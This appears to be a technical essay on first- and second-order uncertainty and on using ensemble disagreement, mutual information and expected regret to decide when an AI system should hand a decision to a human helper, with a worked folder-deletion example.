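# Uncertainty about uncertainty as a signal for AI systems to stop and defer

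## Two kinds of uncertainty and the decision to defer

Second-order uncertainty is doubt about a probability. A weather service that puts the chance of rain at 80 percent has first-order uncertainty because it does not know whether rain will fall. A single probability distribution over the two outcomes (0.8 for rain, 0.2 for none) expresses this uncertainty. If the service also doubts the 80 percent, because the true chance could as easily be 65 or 95 percent, it has second-order uncertainty. An AI system can have both kinds. Some researchers propose using the second kind as a signal for deferral, which means handing a decision to a person or to another system, usually a stronger one. The standard signal in existing systems that defer is first-order, the probability of the model's top answer. Using second-order uncertainty is therefore justified only if it catches something this simpler signal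 misses.

Most classifiers report only first-order uncertainty. *Second-Order Uncertainty Quantification* (2023) distinguishes three levels of prediction: a single label, a probability for each label, and a probability distribution over those probabilities. *Uncertainty Quantification with Proper Scoring Rules* (Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier, 2025) says that a model at the middle level "pretends full certainty" about the distribution it reports. This happens because training keeps only one of the many versions of a model that would fit the training data about equally well, and loses any trace of how much they would have disagreed. *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (Sale, Hofman and colleagues, 2024) makes this point about probabilistic classifiers in general.

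A prediction for a yes-or-no outcome could take the form of a Beta distribution, a curve over the possible probabilities from 0 to 1, as in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2022). Beta(8, 2) and Beta(80, 20) both have a mean of 0.8, so the mean alone can't distinguish them. But the first has a standard deviation of 0.12, and the second has a standard deviation of 0.04.

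A cruder way to get at the same thing is an ensemble: several models, called members, that engineers train for the same task. Each member gives its own probability, and the spread of those probabilities stands in for the curve. (A credal set goes without weights altogether and keeps only a set of distributions that all count as plausible.)

### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

First-order uncertainty is doubt about an outcome, and second-order uncertainty is doubt about a probability. People often confuse this with the separate distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, which is about where the doubt comes from. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance or noise and would remain even if the true probabilities were known. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's own ignorance, and the model could remove it by learning more.

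Treating first-order uncertainty as aleatoric and second-order uncertainty as epistemic is often harmless, but a coin toss shows where it fails. The probability of heads is 0.5, and most people would call this uncertainty aleatoric. But someone who knew the full physical state of the coin could predict the toss better than chance, and *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) argues that the same uncertainty has then become epistemic. The 0.5 is still a first-order statement, because it is a single distribution over two outcomes. The model of analysis has changed, and the line between aleatoric and epistemic is clear only within a given model. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, accordingly treat the split as "a modeling convention" and not as a property of the data.

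The textbook definition, which identifies epistemic uncertainty with whatever more training data would remove, has a more serious problem. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, constructs a counterexample. A hidden bit is 0 or 1 with equal probability. All the training data come from one place, where the labels are coin flips unrelated to the bit, but the model must predict the label at a second place, where the label equals the bit. The prediction stays at 0.5 however many examples the model gets from the first place, although one example from the second would reveal the bit. The uncertainty is clearly due to ignorance, and the usual measure (mutual information, below) counts all of it as epistemic, yet no amount of ordinary training data reduces it. Young proves that no classification of uncertainty can be consistent with both the measure and the textbook definition.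 The looser definition, "could be removed by learning more of some kind", still works in this case. It also seems the right one for deferral, since a person who can look at the second place could give the model the information it lacks.

Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, collect similar disagreements. Suppose a learner has ruled out every possibility except that the probability of some event is 0 or that it is 1. Epistemic uncertainty is then at its maximum for researchers who measure it by disagreement, but almost zero for those who measure it by how many models remain plausible, since only two are left. Another disagreement arises when someone fits a straight line to curved data. The leftover error is aleatoric to those who take the straight line as given, because more data won't remove it, and epistemic to those who would try a curve.

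In practice, the two estimates may hardly differ. Kirchhof and colleagues cite experiments by Mucsányi and colleagues (2024) in which aleatoric and epistemic estimates had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999 across a wide range of methods. At 0.999, both estimates rank the cases in almost the same order, so a system would defer on almost the same cases whichever one it used.

### Five forecasts, with the measures worked out

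Suppose a software agent proposes to delete a folder, and five models each estimate the probability that the deletion is safe. In case A, all five give 0.8. In case B, they give 0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.96 and 0.10, which also average 0.8.

Entropy is the usual measure of first-order uncertainty. For an outcome with probability p it is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

in bits. It is zero when p is 0 or 1 and reaches its peak of one bit at 0.5. (With more than two outcomes, one sums −p log₂ p over all of them.) The entropy of the averaged prediction is the total entropy. Writing p̄ for the average, total entropy is H(p̄), and H(0.8) is about 0.72 bits. It depends on the average alone, so it is the same in A and B.

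To separate the cases one has to go back to the members. Take the entropy of each member's own prediction, average these, and subtract the result from the total:

mutual information = H(p̄) − (1/M) Σ H(pₘ)

where M is the number of members and pₘ the probability that member m gives. In case A every member has an entropy of 0.72 bits, the subtraction leaves nothing, and mutual information is zero. In case B each member is fairly sure of itself, though not of the same thing. The average member entropy is only 0.226 bits and mutual information is 0.496, or about 0.50.

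Gillis and Trappenberg credit the use of this decomposition in machine learning to two 2018 papers, one by Depeweg and colleagues and one by Smith and Gal. Researchers conventionally treat the average member entropy as the aleatoric part and mutual information as the epistemic part. Hofman and colleagues interpret mutual information more concretely, as the amount by which a forecaster's expected loss would fall if someone revealed the true distribution before the forecast. This interpretation assumes that the loss is logarithmic and that the members fairly represent what the truth might be. The second assumption matters a great deal because mutual information of zero, as in case A, shows that the five models agree, and five models with the same gap in their training data would agree too.

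Variance offers a parallel route, and a trap. The variance of a yes-or-no outcome with probability p̄ is p̄(1 − p̄), which comes to 0.16 in both cases. This is a first-order measure, as blind to the difference between A and B as total entropy. The variance of the members' predictions,

member variance = (1/M) Σ (pₘ − p̄)²

is 0 in A and about 0.12 in B. Sale and colleagues connect the two through the law of total variance, by which the variance of the outcome equals the average of pₘ(1 − pₘ) within the members plus the variance between them.

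| Measure | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Average probability of "safe" | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Total entropy (bits) | 0.722 | 0.722 |
| Average member entropy (bits) | 0.722 | 0.226 |
| Mutual information (bits) | 0 | 0.496 |
| Variance of the outcome | 0.160 | 0.160 |
| Average variance within members | 0.160 | 0.037 |
| Member variance | 0 | 0.123 |

The same split exists for models that predict a quantity, such as a temperature. Each ensemble member predicts a mean and a variance. The average of the variances is the aleatoric part, and the variance of the means is the epistemic part.

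A report that a new signal "beats plain variance" is therefore ambiguous. If the baseline was the variance of the outcome, the result suggests that information about the members' disagreement is useful. If the baseline was the variance between members, both signals were second-order, and the result doesn't show whether second-order signals beat first-order ones. "Entropy" is also ambiguous. It can mean the entropy of one model's prediction or the total entropy of an ensemble, which benefits from combining several models even if no one measures how they differ.

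### What counts as a good signal for deferral

Research on classifiers that may decline to answer goes back to 1970. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) divides the reasons for declining into ambiguity, where a case is hard to call, and novelty, where it is unlike the training data. Ambiguity is close to what first-order signals ordinarily measure, and the hope for second-order signals is largely that they can detect novelty.

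Abstention means declining to answer, and deferral means also passing the case to someone else. A model can learn to abstain if "I don't know" is one of the answers it can choose. *GLiDE* (Allahyar, White and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this learned abstention from deferral because whoever runs the system applies deferral after the model has produced its probabilities, and can change the threshold at any time without retraining.

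Coverage is the share of cases that the system decides itself. Selective risk is the average loss on those cases, which is the error rate if every mistake counts as 1. GLiDE, a family of models that choose from a fixed list of answers in a single pass, illustrates the trade-off between them. On a sample of benchmark questions, the 27-billion-parameter version, V1.2, was right 81.5 percent of the time when it answered everything. When it answered only if its top answer had a probability of at least 0.8, coverage fell to 68 percent and selective risk fell from 18.5 to 5 percent. With a threshold of 0.9, coverage was 56 percent and selective risk was 2.6 percent.

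Applied to 1,000 questions, that last figure means the system would keep 560 and get about 15 wrong. It would defer the other 440, of which it would have got roughly 170 wrong and 270 right. A first-order signal from one model therefore removes more than nine tenths of the errors, but most of the questions it defers didn't need deferring. A better signal would help mainly by reducing these unnecessary deferrals.

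A risk-coverage curve plots the error rate on accepted cases against the share of cases accepted, at every confidence threshold. A lower curve is better, and many papers summarize it by the area underneath. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, object that this area gives too much weight to confident mistakes, because an error on a high-confidence case raises the error rate at every lower threshold. They divide the number of errors by all cases instead of only the accepted ones, so that the area becomes the average risk of an undetected failure. This substantially changed the ranking of methods on five of their six data sets, so a narrow win on the ordinary area may not mean much.

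The other common score is AUROC, the chance that a signal ranks a random bad case above a random good one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC ignores how often the model is wrong, as Traub and colleagues also point out. If a model errs half the time and its signal ranks every error above every correct answer, its AUROC is 1, but at 90 percent coverage 44 percent of its decisions are still wrong. A model that errs once in a hundred cases and has a useless signal scores 0.5, yet it is far safer to run unsupervised.

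Deferral depends on detecting a model's mistakes, but many experiments test whether a measure detects inputs unlike the training data. Sale and colleagues trained five networks on pictures of clothing and then mixed in handwritten digits. Mutual information detected the digits with an AUROC of 0.895, and the variance-based measure did so with 0.882. This is decent evidence that the two disagreement measures are nearly interchangeable for detecting that kind of distribution shift (a difference between the conditions of training and use), but not that either one detects the errors a model makes on pictures of clothing.

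A model can rank cases well without giving accurate probabilities. It is calibrated if, for example, the answers to which it gives 90 percent are right 90 percent of the time. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (Albzour and Lam, 2026) compared the better of two networks with the average of both, using 917 images of cervical cells. Accuracy did not differ significantly. Averaging improved the ranking, halving the area under the risk-coverage curve from 0.0045 to 0.0022 and raising the coverage at which the system made no errors from 18 to 73 percent. But it made calibration worse, and the number of abnormal cells missed at full coverage rose from 10 to 14.

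The study used a small data set and only two networks, but it is useful here because its signal was a first-order measure, the top probability of the averaged prediction. The whole improvement came from averaging in a second model, without measuring how far the two disagreed. When a second-order signal beats a single model's confidence, the gain may also come only from having more than one model, so the fair comparison for mutual information is the total entropy of the same ensemble.

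### Chow's rule

None of these scores settles where to put the threshold. The classic answer is Chow's, from 1970: defer when the expected loss of deciding exceeds the cost of deferring. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, state it formally. For a case x, find the decision d with the smallest expected loss,

r(x) = min over d of Σ p(y | x) · loss(y, d)

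where the sum runs over the possible outcomes y. Decide if r(x) is below the deferral cost c, and hand the case over if it is above. At exact equality either choice will do. Later methods train the deferral rule along with the model, or defer on an estimate of regret, which is the part of the expected loss that knowing the true probabilities would save.

With two outcomes, a loss of 1 for any mistake and a loss of c for deferring, the rule reduces to two thresholds, which *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) describes. If the probability of the first outcome is above 1 − c, the system chooses that outcome. If it is below c, the system chooses the second, and in between it defers. Only the probability's position relative to the thresholds matters, so when c is 0.2, probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision.

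Suppose a wrong decision about the folder has a loss of 1, whether the agent deletes something that mattered or keeps something that did not, and asking a human reviewer has a loss of 0.25. The thresholds are then 0.75 and 0.25. In both cases A and B, the average probability of "safe" is 0.8, so deleting has an expected loss of 0.2 and the agent deletes.

Chow's rule treats the two cases the same whatever the losses, because it uses only the average. If the loss from a harmful deletion is 10 instead of 1, the expected loss of deleting the folder rises to 2, the expected loss of keeping it is 0.8, and the rule defers to the reviewer in both cases.

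Stating the goal differently doesn't help either. Franc and colleagues prove that seeking the highest coverage at a guaranteed selective risk, or the lowest selective risk at a guaranteed coverage, leads to the same kind of strategy as Chow's, which orders the cases by expected loss and cuts the list somewhere. Any signal that gives the same order works as well as the expected loss, and no signal can do better. But the proof assumes that the true probabilities are known, and in case B the agent doesn't know them. Four models there put the chance of harm at 4 percent or less, the fifth puts it at 90 percent, and none of them gave the 0.8 on which the agent acts. The proof therefore leaves open whether the system should treat A and B alike.

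## When uncertainty about a probability should change the decision

There is a serious argument for treating A and B alike even though the agent doesn't know the true probabilities. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) attributes it to Bayesians, who give each candidate model a weight and revise the weights as data arrive to get the posterior. On this view, an agent that has to act gains nothing from knowing whether its doubt comes from chance or from ignorance.

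### The argument that it makes no difference

The argument needs four premises.

1. The posterior deserves trust, so each weight is the right probability that the forecast it belongs to is the true one.
2. The agent wants the lowest expected loss and nothing else.
3. Deferring costs the same in every case.
4. The agent makes the choice once, and what it learns from the outcome has no later use.

Let wₘ be the weight of member m, and pₘ(y) the probability that this member gives to outcome y. The expected loss of a decision d is then

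Σₘ wₘ Σ_y pₘ(y) · loss(y, d) = Σ_y p̄(y) · loss(y, d)

where p̄(y) = Σₘ wₘ pₘ(y) is the averaged prediction. The two sides differ only in the order of summation. The individual forecasts have dropped out, and they can't come back through the cost of deferring, because that cost is a constant c. So the agent should decide when the smallest expected loss under p̄ is at most c, and defer otherwise. This is Chow's rule with the average in place of the true probabilities, and the average is 0.8 in both cases.

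Franc and Paplham (2025), in *Epistemic Reject Option Prediction*, derive the same rule for models with continuous parameters. Their derivation shows that the freedom to refuse a decision is not enough by itself to create an exception to the Bayesian argument, although Hüllermeier and Waegeman list it as one. If the penalty for refusing is fixed, refusing is one more action with a known loss, and the average probability still determines whether to refuse.

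A system can rank cases for deferral without knowing the penalty for deferring. Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning*, prove that accepting cases in order of expected loss, lowest first, minimizes the expected area under the risk-coverage curve. Each accepted case counts in the average loss at every later point on the curve, so the cases with the lowest expected loss should come first. By the system's own beliefs, a case's expected loss is its total uncertainty, a first-order measure. Researchers often use risk-coverage curves to compare measures of disagreement, a practice that Hofman and colleagues call "somewhat questionable". If the premises hold, a disagreement score can at best match total uncertainty on these curves.

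### What the helper knows

The fixed cost is the least realistic premise. A person who takes over a decision also makes mistakes, and makes more of them on some cases than on others. Research on learning to defer takes this into account. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, give the whole system a single loss, which is the model's loss on the cases it keeps plus the helper's loss on the cases it hands over. If every mistake counts as 1 and asking about case x costs c(x), the best policy is to hand over when

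1 − max over y of p(y | x) > P(the helper is wrong | x) + c(x)

The left side is the model's chance of error. If the right side is the same for every case, the condition reduces to Chow's rule.

Suppose that the five forecasts about the folder are equally likely to be right, and that a helper knows which one is. In case B, the helper deletes the folder if one of the first four forecasts is right, with an error of 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 or 0.04. If the fifth is right, the helper keeps the folder, with an error of 0.10. The average error is 0.04, compared with 0.20 when the agent decides alone. In case A, the five forecasts are identical, so knowing which is right leaves the error at 0.20. If asking the helper adds a penalty of 0.10, deferring lowers the total from 0.20 to 0.14 in case B but raises it to 0.30 in case A. Deferring is therefore worthwhile only in case B, even though the averaged prediction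 is the same in both cases.

This result depends on what the helper knows. A helper who has learned from the same data as the models, and has the same gaps, also arrives at 0.8 and deletes the folder. Asking then costs 0.10 and saves nothing in either case, so an agent that defers on disagreement wastes that 0.10 on B. At the other extreme, a helper may be able to open the folder and see whether anything in it matters, a kind of side information that Mozannar and Sontag allow for. Such a helper makes no mistakes, so deferring is worthwhile in both cases and disagreement is again irrelevant.

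| Helper | Error after asking, case A | Error after asking, case B | Worth asking at a cost of 0.10? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares the models' ignorance | 0.20 | 0.20 | Neither |
| Knows which forecast is right | 0.20 | 0.04 | Only B |
| Can see the outcome itself | 0 | 0 | Both |

Most real helpers fall somewhere between these. Suppose a reviewer recognises a share q of the dangerous folders, those for which the fifth forecast is right, and never raises a false alarm. Asking in case B then saves 0.16q, so at a cost of 0.10 the reviewer is worth consulting only if they catch at least 62.5 percent of the dangerous folders.

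The difference between the cases is sharper when the losses are unequal. With a loss of 10 for a harmful deletion, 1 for keeping a useless folder, and a fixed 0.25 for deferring, both cases went to a reviewer under Chow's rule. Suppose that the 0.25 covers only the act of asking and that the reviewer knows which forecast is right. On its own, the agent would keep the folder in both cases, with an expected loss of 0.8. Asking lowers the expected total to 0.22 + 0.25 = 0.47 in case B but raises it to 0.8 + 0.25 = 1.05 in case A. Chow's rule therefore gave the right decision in case B and the wrong one in case A.

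Mozannar and Sontag's condition uses the helper's error rate on cases like x, which they estimate from records of the helper's past decisions. It includes no measure of disagreement. Their method adds "defer" to the model's list of possible answers. Training always rewards the correct label, and it also rewards "defer" on examples the helper got right. With enough data, the model then defers exactly where the helper is at least as likely as the model to be right. If such records exist, disagreement among the members is at most one useful input. It matters more for unfamiliar cases, where the helper has no track record either.

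They also show that it can be a mistake to train the model first and add a deferral rule afterwards. In their example, the data contain two groups, the helper classifies the larger one perfectly, and the model can only draw a straight boundary. A model trained alone is fitted to both groups and probably separates the classes in neither. If the model and the rule are trained together, the model specialises in the smaller group and defers to the helper on the larger one, a result that no uncertainty signal added to the first model could match.

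### Deferring on regret

Franc and Paplham's own proposal, the epistemic reject option, is for systems that should abstain where they have too little training data. It changes the penalty for deciding to the regret, loss(y, d) − loss(y, d*), where d is the system's decision and d* is the decision that someone who knew the true probabilities would make. The penalty for rejecting a case is a fixed δ.

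The derivation has two steps. First, take the set of accepted cases as given. The term loss(y, d*) doesn't depend on what the system does, so the best decision on each accepted case is still the one with the lowest expected loss under the averaged prediction. Second, look at each case separately. Accepting it costs the expected regret

E(x) = expected loss of d − expected loss of d*

with both expectations taken over the posterior, and rejecting it costs δ. The system should therefore decide when E(x) ≤ δ and defer when E(x) is larger.

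The epistemic reject option counts only avoidable losses and is equivalent to learning to defer to a perfectly informed helper, with a penalty of δ for deferring. Adding the expected loss of d* to both options shows why. The loss from deciding now becomes the ordinary expected loss, and the loss from rejecting becomes δ plus the expected loss of someone who knows the true probabilities. The difference between the options stays the same, so the rule does too. For the folder, E(x) is 0.20 − 0.04 = 0.16 in case B and 0 in case A.

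The usual measures of disagreement are this same quantity under other losses. Suppose the agent reports a probability distribution and loses −log₂ of the probability it gave to the outcome that occurs. Its best report is p̄, with expected loss H(p̄). Someone who knew that member m was right would report pₘ, with expected loss H(pₘ). The average difference, total entropy minus average member entropy, is mutual information. Under squared loss, the agent reports a number, and its best report is the mean, μ̄. If member m is right, with mean μₘ, the regret is (μ̄ − μₘ)², which averages to the variance of the members' means. When the outcome is coded as 0 or 1, that is the member variance.

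A third case, C, shows that the choice of loss matters. Its five forecasts are 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0, which again average 0.8.

| Loss | Expected regret | Case A | Case B | Case C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for any mistake | Average top probability minus top probability of the average | 0 | 0.16 | 0 |
| Logarithmic | Mutual information (bits) | 0 | 0.496 | 0.113 |
| Squared | Member variance | 0 | 0.123 | 0.020 |

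The forecasts in case C differ on how safe the deletion is, but all of them favour deleting. An informed helper would delete too, so the agent gains nothing by asking, even though mutual information and member variance are above zero. Hofman and colleagues note that the measure in the first row is unaffected by any disagreement that leaves the most likely label unchanged. This is an advantage for an agent that only has to choose between deleting and keeping.

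Franc and Paplham tested the idea in 3,000 simulated trials, fitting cubic curves to points with uneven noise. At every training set size, deferring on expected regret left less regret on the accepted cases than deferring on total uncertainty. With few training points, the two rules performed almost identically because most of the total uncertainty came from ignorance. The result confirms the theorem but is weak evidence about how the rules compare in practice, since the system was given the right family of curves, the exact noise level and an exact posterior.

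### Limits on both risk and regret

A system that defers only when expected regret is high will act whenever it knows the odds, however uncertain the outcome. If all five forecasts put the chance of harm at 50 percent, expected regret is zero, so the system decides and is wrong half the time. An operator could reasonably want to limit the overall error rate as well as avoidable errors.

Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, solve this combined problem. For each case, let a(x) be the expected loss that would remain for someone who knew the true probabilities, and let e(x) be the model's regret. Together they make up its risk, a(x) + e(x). The system should have the highest possible coverage while its average risk on accepted cases stays at or below r and its average regret stays at or below γ. Their Theorem 1 is that the best rule accepts a case when

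(1 − λ) · a(x) + λ · e(x) ≤ τ

for some threshold τ and some λ between 1/2 and 1. The limits r and γ determine both numbers.

The proof begins by replacing the limits on averages with limits on totals. Take an optimal rule with coverage ρ. Its total risk is at most rρ and its total regret at most γρ. No other rule can meet these totals with higher coverage, because its averages would then be below r and γ and it would have beaten the optimal rule. Totals are simple sums over cases, so the standard method of Lagrange multipliers applies. It puts a price on each limit, u ≥ 0 per unit of risk and v ≥ 0 per unit of regret, and a limit that doesn't bind has a price of zero. Accepting a case gains one unit of coverage and costs u · (a(x) + e(x)) + v · e(x). The system should accept when the cost is below the gain:

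u · a(x) + (u + v) · e(x) < 1

Dividing by 2u + v makes the two weights add up to one, which gives λ = (u + v) / (2u + v). Since neither price is negative, λ lies between 1/2 and 1. (If both prices are zero, the system accepts everything.)

If only the risk limit binds, v is zero and λ is 1/2. The two parts then count equally, so the system defers on total uncertainty, as in Chow's rule. If only the regret limit binds, u is zero and λ is 1, which gives the epistemic reject option. λ is never below 1/2 because regret counts towards both limits and noise towards only one.

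For the folder, if every mistake has a loss of 1 and the posterior is assumed correct, a is 0.20 and e is 0 in case A, while a is 0.04 and e is 0.16 in case B. At λ = 1/2, both cases score 0.10. At λ = 3/4, A scores 0.05 and B scores 0.13, so the system defers B first under any binding limit on regret. In a noisier case where all five forecasts were 0.65, the chance of error would be 0.35, all of it noise. The system would defer that case before B if λ were below about 0.66, and after B if λ were higher.

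The theorem assumes that ties between scores have probability zero. This assumption fails when every mistake counts as 1, because regret is then exactly zero wherever the model picks the best label. When scores tie, the system may have to accept a random fraction of the tied cases. A more serious restriction is that the theorem uses the true values of a(x) and e(x), but a deployed system has only estimates. Paplhám and colleagues could only approximate the true values, using data in which many people had labelled each item.

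The same weighted sum describes imperfect helpers. Suppose a helper removes a share s of the loss that comes from chance and a share t of the regret. Asking then saves s · a(x) + t · e(x), which corresponds to λ = t / (s + t). A helper who knows which forecast is right has s = 0 and t = 1, so λ is 1, while a helper who can see the outcome has s = t = 1, so λ is 1/2. A helper could also fall outside the theorem's range, for instance a reviewer who can look up the answer in familiar cases but does no better than the model in unfamiliar ones, and disagreement should then count for less than noise.

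*A unified decision model for Bayesian ambiguity and non-affine statistics* (2026) implies other goals, besides limiting regret, that differ from minimizing expected loss. Averaging the forecasts and then evaluating the result gives the same answer as evaluating each forecast and then averaging if the evaluation is linear (strictly, affine) in the probabilities, but generally not otherwise. Suppose a safety rule forbids any deletion whose true chance of harm is above 25 percent. Under the averaged prediction, the chance is 20 percent in both A and B, so the agent may proceed. Under the separate forecasts, deletion certainly complies in case A but has a 20 percent chance of breaking the rule in case B. An operator who cares about compliance with such a rule therefore has a reason to treat the cases differently, even with a fixed deferral cost and a trusted posterior.

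### When the weights can't be trusted

The five equal weights in case B were an assumption. If the fifth forecast has weight w and the other four share the rest equally, the chance of harm is 0.025 + 0.875w. When w is 0.20, the chance is 0.20, and an agent with a fixed deferral cost of 0.25 deletes the folder. If w is above about 0.26, the agent should defer, and above 0.54 the folder is more likely than not to matter. In case A, changing the weights has no effect. So disagreement also indicates how much a decision depends on weights that may be wrong.

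A Bayesian can reply that doubt about the weights is more uncertainty to average over, which again gives a single number. This is correct if the agent has some higher-level set of weights that it trusts. If it has none, it can't compute the average, and some researchers then turn to worst-case rules, which judge a decision by the least favourable plausible distribution.

Outcomes alone are little help in correcting the weights. If a thousand unrelated folders like A and a thousand like B were each deleted once, about 200 deletions in each group would do harm, so the two records would look the same. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) makes the general point that epistemic uncertainty cannot be accounted for when training consists of minimising loss on outcomes. The training data contain only samples of what happened, not the probabilities themselves.

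Disagreement can also be too low. Suppose all five members assign a probability of 0.8, as in case A, but the true probability that deletion is safe is 0.3. The agent deletes and is wrong with probability 0.7, while an informed helper would keep the folder and be wrong with probability 0.3. The true regret is 0.4, but every measure based on the members gives zero. *Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete* (2025) lists estimation bias as one of five sources of epistemic uncertainty, along with approximation error and uncertainty from the data, the training procedure and the distribution. According to Paplhám and colleagues, Jiménez and colleagues (2026) measured the effect by retraining models on many data sets drawn from a known process, and found that second-order methods captured part of the variance among the trained models but none of their bias. Mutual information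 is therefore the regret expected under the posterior, which can be far too low when the posterior is biased.

### When the agent will face the choice again

The last premise was that the agent chooses only once. Suppose instead that it has a batch of similar folders, and that the same one of the five forecasts is right for all of them. The agent deletes the first folder and finds out whether the deletion did harm. In case B, a harmful deletion raises the probability of harm for the next folder from 20 to 81 percent, because the fifth forecast is now by far the most credible. A harmless deletion lowers it to about 5 percent. In case A, the probability stays at 20 percent either way.

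The expected error on the second folder in case B falls from 0.20 to about 0.075. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2025) calls this kind of drop the expected uncertainty reduction, defined as the expected loss of the best action now minus the expected loss of the best action after some number of further observations. Here, one observation reduces expected loss by 0.125, and an unlimited number would reduce it by 0.16, which is the expected regret. If the agent updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule, this reduction is what decision theorists have long called the expected value of information.

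Deferral that would be far too burdensome for a single case can be justified when the answer applies to many. If a helper's answer about the first folder also settles which forecast holds for a hundred others, it saves 0.16 on each of them, or about 16 in total. In case A, the answer saves nothing, however large the batch.

### Uncertainty defined by the decision

Bickford Smith and colleagues argue more broadly that researchers should first state which decision a prediction will inform, and then define uncertainty as the expected loss of the best action. If the action is to report a number and the loss is squared error, uncertainty is the outcome's variance. If the action is to report a distribution and the loss is logarithmic, it is the outcome's entropy. Two people with different decisions to make may therefore need different measures of uncertainty for the same prediction.

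They argue in part that "aleatoric" and "epistemic" have too many meanings, which is a common complaint. They add that researchers have used "aleatoric uncertainty" for both the randomness in the data and the average entropy of the ensemble members' predictions, which are equal only in special cases.

Bickford Smith and colleagues also tested how well mutual information predicts the fall in entropy that infinite data would bring. They used very simple models that allow exact calculation and are sure to find the true process eventually, but the prediction was still often far off when the models had little data. The calculation relies on the model to simulate its own future observations, and a model trained on little data simulates them badly. This is a problem for deferral, because people most want a signal of ignorance when data is scarce. Bickford Smith and colleagues warn that uncertainty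 alone does not reliably show whether a model deserves trust, and that only tests against outside data can.

Later experiments support the claim that the right measure depends on the task. When Hofman and colleagues had a random forest abstain on its most uncertain cases, total uncertainty worked best if it was computed with the same loss they used for scoring. Mutual information was best for telling familiar images from unfamiliar ones. With pictures of house numbers as the unfamiliar images, an ensemble trained on small photographs reached an AUROC of 0.872 using mutual information and 0.776 using the measure that registers only disagreement about the top label. The order was reversed for choosing which examples to label next, where the top-label measure did best.

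Other researchers want to keep the old distinction. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) cites a work whose title describes the dichotomy as "Meaningful and Indispensable for Machine Learning". Paplhám and colleagues take a middle position. They agree that researchers must specify the decision, but their theorem gives the two components separate roles once an operator limits both risk and regret.

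In practice, someone has to specify the loss, which Bickford Smith and colleagues concede can be hard. A hospital that screens one kind of image can estimate the harm from a missed case and how often its specialists err. A general-purpose agent may delete a folder, send an email and change a database within the same hour, and each action has a different loss and a different helper. Its developers can't specify all of these in advance, so they are likely to use a generic measure of disagreement instead.

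## Disagreement between the members of an ensemble

How informative a measure of disagreement is depends on how the members came to differ. Engineers can build a deep ensemble by training the same network several times on the same data, each time from different random starting weights. They can also give each member a different random sample of the data, as in a random forest. Both methods require training many models, so other methods save computation by imitating an ensemble with a single network. Dropout switches off a random selection of the network's units on each pass, so thirty passes over one input give thirty forecasts. Bayesian methods such as the Laplace approximation fit a probability distribution over the network's weights and draw new weights for each forecast. Large language models cost too much to train repeatedly, so researchers usually vary the prompt or compare models from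 different companies.

Disagreement between ensemble members serves as a proxy for epistemic uncertainty. Networks that fit the training data give roughly the same answer when the data determine it, even if they started from different weights. Otherwise, their answers depend on chance differences in training and diverge. *Ensemble-based Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) describes epistemic uncertainty in Bayesian terms, as higher when the posterior is less concentrated.

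An ensemble can be treated as a small sample from the posterior. Deep ensembles usually have five to ten members, and Wimmer and colleagues warn in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* that so few will tend to miss the less likely models. If one plausible model in ten predicts a high chance of harm, a random five-member ensemble has a 59 percent chance of containing no such model, and a ten-member ensemble has a 35 percent chance.

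### Errors that the members share

Disagreement measures how much a forecast depends on whatever the engineers varied, so varying only the starting weights can't reveal a gap in the training data.

Suppose each of five members is wrong on 20 percent of yes-or-no cases. If their errors were independent, all five would be wrong together about 3 times in 10,000. If half of each member's errors come from a shared cause, all five are wrong together in at least 10 percent of cases. Because the members agree on those cases, a system that defers only when they disagree will answer them all incorrectly.

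Wimmer and colleagues trained ten-member ensembles on as little as 1 percent of two image collections. The networks classified poorly because they had too little data, yet mutual information, which measures their disagreement, stayed low. On small colour photographs, the average member entropy started high and fell as the networks got more data, although it is supposed to measure the uncertainty that more data can't remove.

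The amount and type of uncertainty also depend on how the disagreement is produced. In another of their experiments, a deep ensemble and a Laplace approximation learned to tell tall rectangles from wide ones and then had to classify random polygons. Both became less certain, but the Laplace approximation gave about five times as much total uncertainty as the ensemble. It also assigned almost all of the increase to ignorance, while the ensemble divided its own increase between ignorance and noise.

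Many systems reuse a network that someone else has trained. Toure and Stephens (2026), in *Not Just How Much, But Where*, examined a common shortcut, keeping such a network fixed and making only its last layers Bayesian. They added noise by replacing some training labels with random ones. When they trained the whole network themselves, each 1 percent rise in estimated aleatoric uncertainty came with a change of at most 0.04 percent in mutual information. With the fixed network, the change was between 0.7 and 1.8 percent. A system that deferred based on mutual information from the fixed network would send people many cases that are merely noisy, which they may be no better at deciding than the system is.

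### Objections to mutual information

Even a perfect sample from the posterior has to be reduced to a score, such as mutual information. Wimmer and colleagues argue that mutual information measures conflict between forecasts, not ignorance. If every probability from 0 to 1 is equally plausible, the usual way to represent knowing nothing, mutual information is only 0.28 bits. It reaches its maximum of 1 bit in the earlier example of a learner who has ruled out every probability except 0 and 1, if those two are equally likely.

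This objection matters little for deferral. A helper who knew the true probability would remove all of the uncertainty in the second state, but in the first, 0.72 bits would remain on average. Mutual information ranks the two states by how much uncertainty such a helper could remove.

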